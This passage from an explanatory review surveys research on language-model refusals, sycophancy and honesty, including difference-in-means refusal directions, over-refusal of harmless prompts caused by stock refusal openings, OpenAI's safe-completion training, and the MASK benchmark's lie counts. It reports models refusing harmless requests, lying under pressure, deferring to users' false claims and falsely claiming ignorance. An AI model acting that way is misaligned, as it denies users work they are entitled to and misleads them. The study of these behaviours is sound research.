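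The team tested three assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a version of each fine-tuned further on both kinds of refusal. They kept 213 sets in which all six models refused the two problem prompts and answered the two controls. For each kind of refusal, they computed a difference-in-means direction from the refused prompts and their controls. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at between 0.70 and 0.79, in layers a quarter to halfway through the models.

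Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction halfway between them. This adds nothing new, because the projection follows from the cosine similarity $c$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

With $c = 0.70$ it is 0.92, but two unrelated directions ($c = 0$) would still give 0.71. A probe on the common direction is more informative: it beat a version trained on shuffled labels by about 0.45 in AUROC, while a probe on the remaining, type-specific part beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11.

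A probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, about the same as on new safety refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was 95% to 96% accurate on that kind but only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on what the two kinds share. A simpler explanation is that the knowledge prompts named things that don't exist. A probe could recognise those prompts by the signal of unfamiliarity that Ferrando and colleagues found in a base model, but that signal wouldn't help with a request about a real person.

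According to the paper, a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In the last layers, the common direction makes words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and words such as "sure" less likely. The difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers also projected both kinds of refusal onto the part of the knowledge direction that is specific to knowledge refusals. The two kinds stayed close together through most of the network and separated sharply only near the end.

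Something about the request must still set off the refusal, so the model can't be refusing first and finding out why afterwards. The probes could already tell the two kinds apart to some extent in early layers, and Zhao and colleagues also found a representation of harm before the markers that lead into the reply. The wording of the reason is more likely to be the part that arrives late. In an example from Son and colleagues, the refusal of the same request sounded more like ignorance when the model was steered along the knowledge-specific part, and more like policy when it was steered along the safety-specific part. If the stated reason can change while the request stays the same, "I don't have that information" is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

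### How example replies cause false refusals

If a model refuses a request it represents as harmless, it must have learned to refuse from something other than harm. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether the cause was the wording of example replies, most of which begin with a stock statement such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" and then explain the danger. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the replies to the harmful requests. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model then answered two sets of harmless questions that contain alarming words and two sets of harmful requests.

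| Replies to harmful requests in training | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Varied refusal statements, then explanation | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
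| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

The usual format did worst on harmless questions. The model trained on it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the version trained on explanations alone gave cheerful instructions. Both versions refused to explain how to blow up a house. The version trained without the refusal statement was slightly less safe on one set of harmful requests, complying with 6% of them compared with 2%. The two versions did about equally well on four harder safety tests.

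The third row is the most surprising, because "Thank you for asking!" has nothing to do with refusing. A fixed opening seems to cause much of the trouble whatever it says, probably because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict that opening after every harmful example, and an alarming word is often enough to predict it. An explanation such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" is harder to predict this way because it depends on what the request is about.

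Kim and Kim checked this by removing words from each question and seeing which removal most affected the model's uncertainty about the first word of its response. They used 79 XSTest questions. When the model had been trained on explanations alone, they judged the influential words relevant to the question's meaning in 99% of cases. This share fell to 9% when the model had been trained on the usual format, and isolated risky words were the main influence in 61% of cases.

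They also tried adding the refusal statement only to replies to requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. The drop for "kill", from 82% to 76%, amounts to only three questions, because there were 50 questions per word. The effect wasn't limited to the chosen word. Attaching the statement to any of the other four words lowered the rate for "money" from 60% to 42%, nearly as far as attaching it to "money" itself (36%).

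These results only partly fit the overlay view. The models still refused nearly all harmful requests and answered many harmless ones, so even the usual format taught them something about harm. The experiment also used little data and no preference training, while commercial assistants are trained with much more data and extensive preference training. Developers have sometimes rewarded a brief apology at the start of a refusal, the kind of fixed opening that caused false refusals in this experiment.

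### Judging the reply instead of the request

OpenAI changed its safety training with GPT-5, released in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this could go wrong. They asked o3, an earlier reasoning model, two questions that sought the same technical details about igniting material used in fireworks. It answered one in full. The other sounded slightly more like a plan to do harm, and o3 replied only that it was sorry but couldn't help, after concluding in its written reasoning, "Under policy we must refuse." The refusal depended on the user's apparent intent, although the information would have been equally dangerous either way.

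Under the new method, called safe completion, a model learns three kinds of response: answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a brief reason and some alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reason about OpenAI's policy before choosing. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

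$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose, with invented scores for helpfulness and safety, that full instructions for something dangerous are very helpful but completely unsafe ($0.9 \times 0 = 0$). A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but nearly useless ($0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$). A refusal that gives a reason and offers safe general advice scores highest of the three ($0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$). But a more detailed reply with a minor safety violation could score higher still ($0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$).

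OpenAI also rewrote the policy behind the safety score. The score used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can therefore give a broad overview when asked about the methods of car thieves. *ALTSTEER*, a 2026 paper on steering refusals towards constructive replies, describes a similar move by other researchers from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

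To test the method, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained to give safe completions gave fewer unsafe replies to requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and was about as safe as the other version on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. Yuan and colleagues also report that it was more helpful and that its remaining failures were less severe. They graded the replies and did not examine activations, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model had become better at representing harm.

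The change makes some refusals more informative. When GPT-5 got the fireworks question that o3 had answered in full, it declined to give detailed instructions, explained that they could enable harm, and offered a checklist of questions for suppliers. A user can tell from this that policy is the obstacle and which part of the request it applies to. But under the new policy, the model must still refuse when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Such a refusal depends on the user's stated purpose and isn't evidence of how dangerous the answer would be.

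## Does a mismatch mean the model says what it does not believe?

An assistant that has Canberra stored, but tells an objecting user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, seems to be saying something it doesn't believe. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. Some state inside the model counts as taking it to be true that Canberra is the capital.
2. The reply conveys something incompatible with that state.
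3. A trained habit produced the reply, and the state did not.

The third premise is needed because people change their minds. Someone who thought a minute ago that Australia's capital was Canberra, but now thinks it is Sydney, is sincere when they say Sydney. Researchers usually measure a model's stored knowledge in a fresh conversation, so they also have to show that the user's objection didn't change the state they measured.

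### Playing a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, argues that a language model does not literally have beliefs. On this view, a chatbot is a language model continuing a dialogue in which one part belongs to a helpful assistant. The model plays that part like an improvising actor, and many versions of the character remain possible until the conversation rules them out. The character can have beliefs, but what it says cannot contradict the model's own beliefs, because the model has none.

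They illustrate this with the game of Twenty Questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, tries to guess it, then gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, so it never had one in mind. An apology could work the same way, with the model continuing the scene as someone who has made a mistake.

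But Canberra is unlike the hidden object, because a capable model will probably name Canberra nearly every time it answers the question from scratch, and will rely on the same fact when asked for directions to the capital. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use this kind of stability to define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to mislead, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They found that larger models passed such consistency checks more often.

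Shanahan and colleagues also limited their view to base models. They thought the effect of fine-tuning was unclear and that the distinction between the model and its characters might start to break down. If training makes the same assistant appear in almost every conversation, the assistant's beliefs and the model's may differ little in practice.

One could also accept the role-play view and apply the argument to the character instead. The assistant presents itself as truthful, and a truthful assistant has little reason to change its answer to Sydney when the user objects without giving a reason. The changed answer misleads the user whether or not the role-play view is right.

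Conflicting confidence signals within a single conversation give the view some support, as do momentary beliefs that differ from stored knowledge. The first premise is therefore easiest to defend when it specifies a measure and a moment, as in "the model rated 'Sydney' as probably false when it wrote that answer".

### Reading from a script

A clerk who reads "We apologise for any inconvenience" from a script isn't lying, even if she feels no regret, because customers recognise the sentence as a courtesy. She can also honestly say "I can't discuss another customer's account" while looking at the account, because she is reporting a rule. A model's "I apologise for the confusion" and "I can't help with that" usually work the same way. The second premise fails for them because neither phrase conveys anything incompatible with what the model has stored.

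Following a script doesn't excuse every statement, though. If the script tells the clerk to say "We have no record of your payment" when the record is on her screen, the customer hears a falsehood, whoever wrote the line. The same is true when a model says "You're right, the capital of Australia is Sydney." One reply can contain both a rote apology and a false assertion, and the second premise clearly holds only for the assertion.

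A refusal can also convey something false if it claims ignorance instead of citing a rule. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, used such claims to train probes. They asked models whether they had knowledge about, for example, assembling firearms from parts. They assumed that the true answer was yes, but that training gave the models a reason to deny it. They report that the probes can detect these lies. The models could have refused honestly by saying "I won't explain that" instead of "I have no knowledge of that".

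Hedges are harder to judge. A model that answers "Canberra" every time understates its confidence when it says "I think it's Canberra", but people also soften claims out of politeness, and listeners may allow for that.

### Habit or revised answer?

Suppose the assistant really asserts that the capital is Sydney. It may have treated the user's claim as evidence and revised its answer, in which case the third premise is false. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that much apparent deference to users is this kind of revision.

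The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added a sentence endorsing a wrong option to each question and varied the source of the endorsement: the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

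The models adopted wrong answers from every kind of source. They followed credible sources much more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user more often than someone without credentials. The prompts also gave sources track records ranging from 20% to 90% correct, and the models followed a source more often when its record was better. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's.

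Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models could distinguish the two cases, because their choices changed between them in a control task where one option earned points only if the user received the reply.

This is good evidence that the models were not trying to win the user's approval. It is weaker evidence against a trained habit, because a habit doesn't depend on who is watching. A habit of deferring to users could also explain why the models gave the user more weight than someone else who offered no more support.

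In a further experiment on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the team identified 1,000 weights (individual parameters) that supported agreement with users' false claims, and set them to zero. On new questions from the same datasets, the Llama model then accepted false claims 37.5% of the time instead of 57.4%, and its general abilities stayed largely intact. But both models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was correcting a mistake.

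When the researchers searched again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same as in the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples recovered 70% to 85% of the original weights. Deferring to users and learning from reliable sources therefore seem to share some mechanisms, but not all.

Low sycophancy scores are hard to interpret because a model that rarely adopts users' suggestions may resist suggestions from any source. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5.

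A model may change its answer without changing what it believes. The four commercial models returned only the letter of an option, with no apology. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish what a model thinks beyond what it says. In Tran's conversations with a much smaller model, P(True) was low for the wrong answers it switched to. That looks more like habit than persuasion, but it is only one signal from one model, so the third premise remains unsettled.

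### Lying, indifference, politeness and error

Even if all three premises hold, the model may not be lying. Under the standard definition that Ren and colleagues use, a lie is a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept. DeVilling (2025) explains in *The Polite Liar* that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care what the truth is.

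The table applies these distinctions to the assistant's reply about Australia.

| | What is going on | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The model takes Canberra to be the capital and says Sydney so that the user will believe it | It says Canberra once the reason to mislead has gone, and its falsehoods depend on what the listener can check |
| Indifference | The model says whatever suits the conversation | The reply varies with the user's tone or wishes, and changing the model's internal signal of truth makes no difference |
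| Politeness | The model apologises but still takes Canberra to be the capital | It goes on using Canberra later in the conversation |
| Plain error | The model takes Sydney to be the capital | It says Sydney to everyone, in fresh conversations too, and its internal signals rate Sydney as true |

Some of this evidence requires access to activations, but Shanahan and colleagues suggest tests that need only the model's answers. Repeated sampling, as in semantic entropy, separates made-up answers, which vary between samples, from false answers that the model gives consistently. A deceptive answer may also stay the same between samples, but it should change with the audience. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot selling a car to two buyers, one who knows only the mileage and one who knows only the age. A dishonest seller would mislead the first about the age and the second about the mileage,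 so a researcher can detect the deception by playing both buyers.

The test for deception can mistake sycophancy for deception, because sycophantic models also tell different people different things. A model that agrees with whatever each buyer says would contradict itself between conversations without any plan to deceive. The researcher has to check whether the falsehoods depend on what each buyer could find out, which would suggest deception, or only on what each buyer has claimed, which would suggest sycophancy.

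### Does training reward sounding right?

DeVilling argues that preference training makes models indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense. Raters favour fluent, helpful and confident replies and mark down "I don't know", so training optimises the impression of reliability while truth "carries no gradient". In one example, a model told a user that it was 3:47 pm in Tokyo, then apologised when the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock. Despite the paper's title, DeVilling doesn't think such a model is deceiving anyone, and locates the indifference in the reward.

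The claim that truth has no influence on the reward is too strong. Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to choose truthful replies, and many developers now also reward correct answers to problems they can check. Preference training also cannot be the source of all confident fabrication, since Kalai and colleagues showed that a base model invents birthdays before any rater has seen its output. DeVilling describes the paper as conceptual and offers its examples only as illustrations.

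A weaker version of the claim has much better support. Leng and colleagues' experiments showed that reward models favour stated confidence even in replies that raters rejected. Training can therefore make a model's answers more accurate without making its tone reflect their accuracy.

DeVilling also makes a useful point about calibration. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, users can't tell which 15 to doubt. DeVilling proposes measuring the problem with a ratio, which should be close to 1:

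$$\Phi = \frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]}$$

Here confidence means how sure the wording sounds, and $E$ denotes an average. If the averages cover many replies, the ratio can be 1 even when the wording doesn't match the evidence in any of them. A model that sounds 90% sure in one reply where the evidence supports 10%, and 10% sure in another where the evidence supports 90%, scores exactly 1. The faithfulness score that Eikema and colleagues used avoids this by comparing how sure the wording sounds with how sure the model is, one claim at a time.

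### A benchmark for lies

MASK is the most direct attempt to count lies. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. The model also answers separate neutral prompts about the same fact three times, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. A language model identifies which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the answers.

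The benchmark counts a model's statement under pressure as a lie when it contradicts the belief inferred from the model's answers to neutral prompts. An evasive reply doesn't count as a lie, and neither does a false statement from a model whose neutral answers are inconsistent. If a model gives the same wrong answer in both settings, the benchmark counts it as inaccurate but honest.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. None of the main models tested was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

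The team also asked GPT-4o, in a follow-up message meant to take it out of its role, whether its previous statement had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This suggests that many of the false statements weren't plain errors, because the model could identify them as false when asked.

Ren and colleagues tried to avoid the problem behind the third premise by excluding prompts that claimed new evidence had emerged, because such a prompt might change the model's belief instead of making it lie. For the first premise, however, they had to assume that the model's answer to a neutral question is its belief. On the role-play view, the neutral prompt brings out one character and the pressure prompt another. One of the six types of example has no neutral question. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that the facts are already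 in the prompt for this type, so the benchmark has to treat them as the model's belief.

The benchmark's scenarios also include an intention to mislead, but it does not test whether the model has that intention. A press officer who knowingly issues a false statement is lying, but a ghostwriter who writes one may not be, and some prompts ask for text that someone else would publish. MASK is therefore stronger evidence that models will write statements they can recognise as false than that they intend anyone to believe those statements. It also reveals little about the Canberra apology, because the user in that case objects without giving the model a reason to mislead.

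### "As an AI, I have no feelings"

The third premise is easiest to support for the sentence "As an AI, I have no feelings". In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced where such denials come from in two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. The formula was almost absent from the vast pretraining text but common in the small set of example conversations used for fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning made the models talk about themselves as AIs by default, and preference training then suppressed claims to have experiences. When Šekrst removed the chat template that marks whose turn it is, most of this trained self-description disappeared.

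These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports trained denial across 115 models, though it counts replies that call the question uncertain as denials. The paper measures whether models' statements about themselves are coherent, because there is no agreed way to check whether they are accurate.

The lack of such a check doesn't end the argument, because the first premise requires only that the model believe some claim about its feelings. It could believe it has feelings and be wrong. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) offers evidence that models may be playing a role when they deny having experiences.

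They told seven commercial models to focus on their own focusing, then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Six of the models described an experience in at least 96% of trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 66%. After control prompts, such as one about Roman history, most of the models almost never did. (Claude 4 Opus did so in every trial even without a preliminary prompt.)

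Berg and colleagues then gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the same instruction to focus on its own focusing, and steered features labelled as deception and role-play. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials with these features suppressed and in 16% with them amplified. It also answered more truthfully on a test of common misconceptions when the features were suppressed than when they were amplified (0.44 compared with 0.20). The researchers argue that if claims of experience were role-play, amplifying role-play should have made them more common.

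Berg and colleagues' own control experiment weakens this argument as an account of ordinary denials. When they suppressed the same features without the special instruction, the model never reported an experience. If the features were sustaining a false denial, suppressing them should have led the model to report an experience in this case too. They use the result to argue that steering didn't simply switch off the model's training, but they accept that their findings can't rule out training artefacts or sophisticated simulation.

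Kaiser and Enderby tested the denials directly, in open models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. They trained their classifiers on questions with known answers. For some of these, the prompt told the model to always say yes or always say no, which helped the classifiers separate what a model takes to be true from what it is about to say. The models said that humans are conscious and that they themselves are not, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful. On this evidence, the denial is a trained sentence that the models may also represent as true. If they do, the second premise fails.

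The classifiers might still miss a hidden belief about feelings. They were trained on questions such as whether language models can secrete digital pheromones, and nobody can check their accuracy on questions about feelings because the correct answers are unknown. They may also be detecting what people commonly write about language models.

Even a reliable reading would show only what a model believes about its feelings, not whether it has any. Šekrst argues that a model's report about itself is evidence only if it refers to the model and depends on the state it describes. The models in that study met neither condition reliably, so their denials of consciousness were no better evidence than their claims of it.
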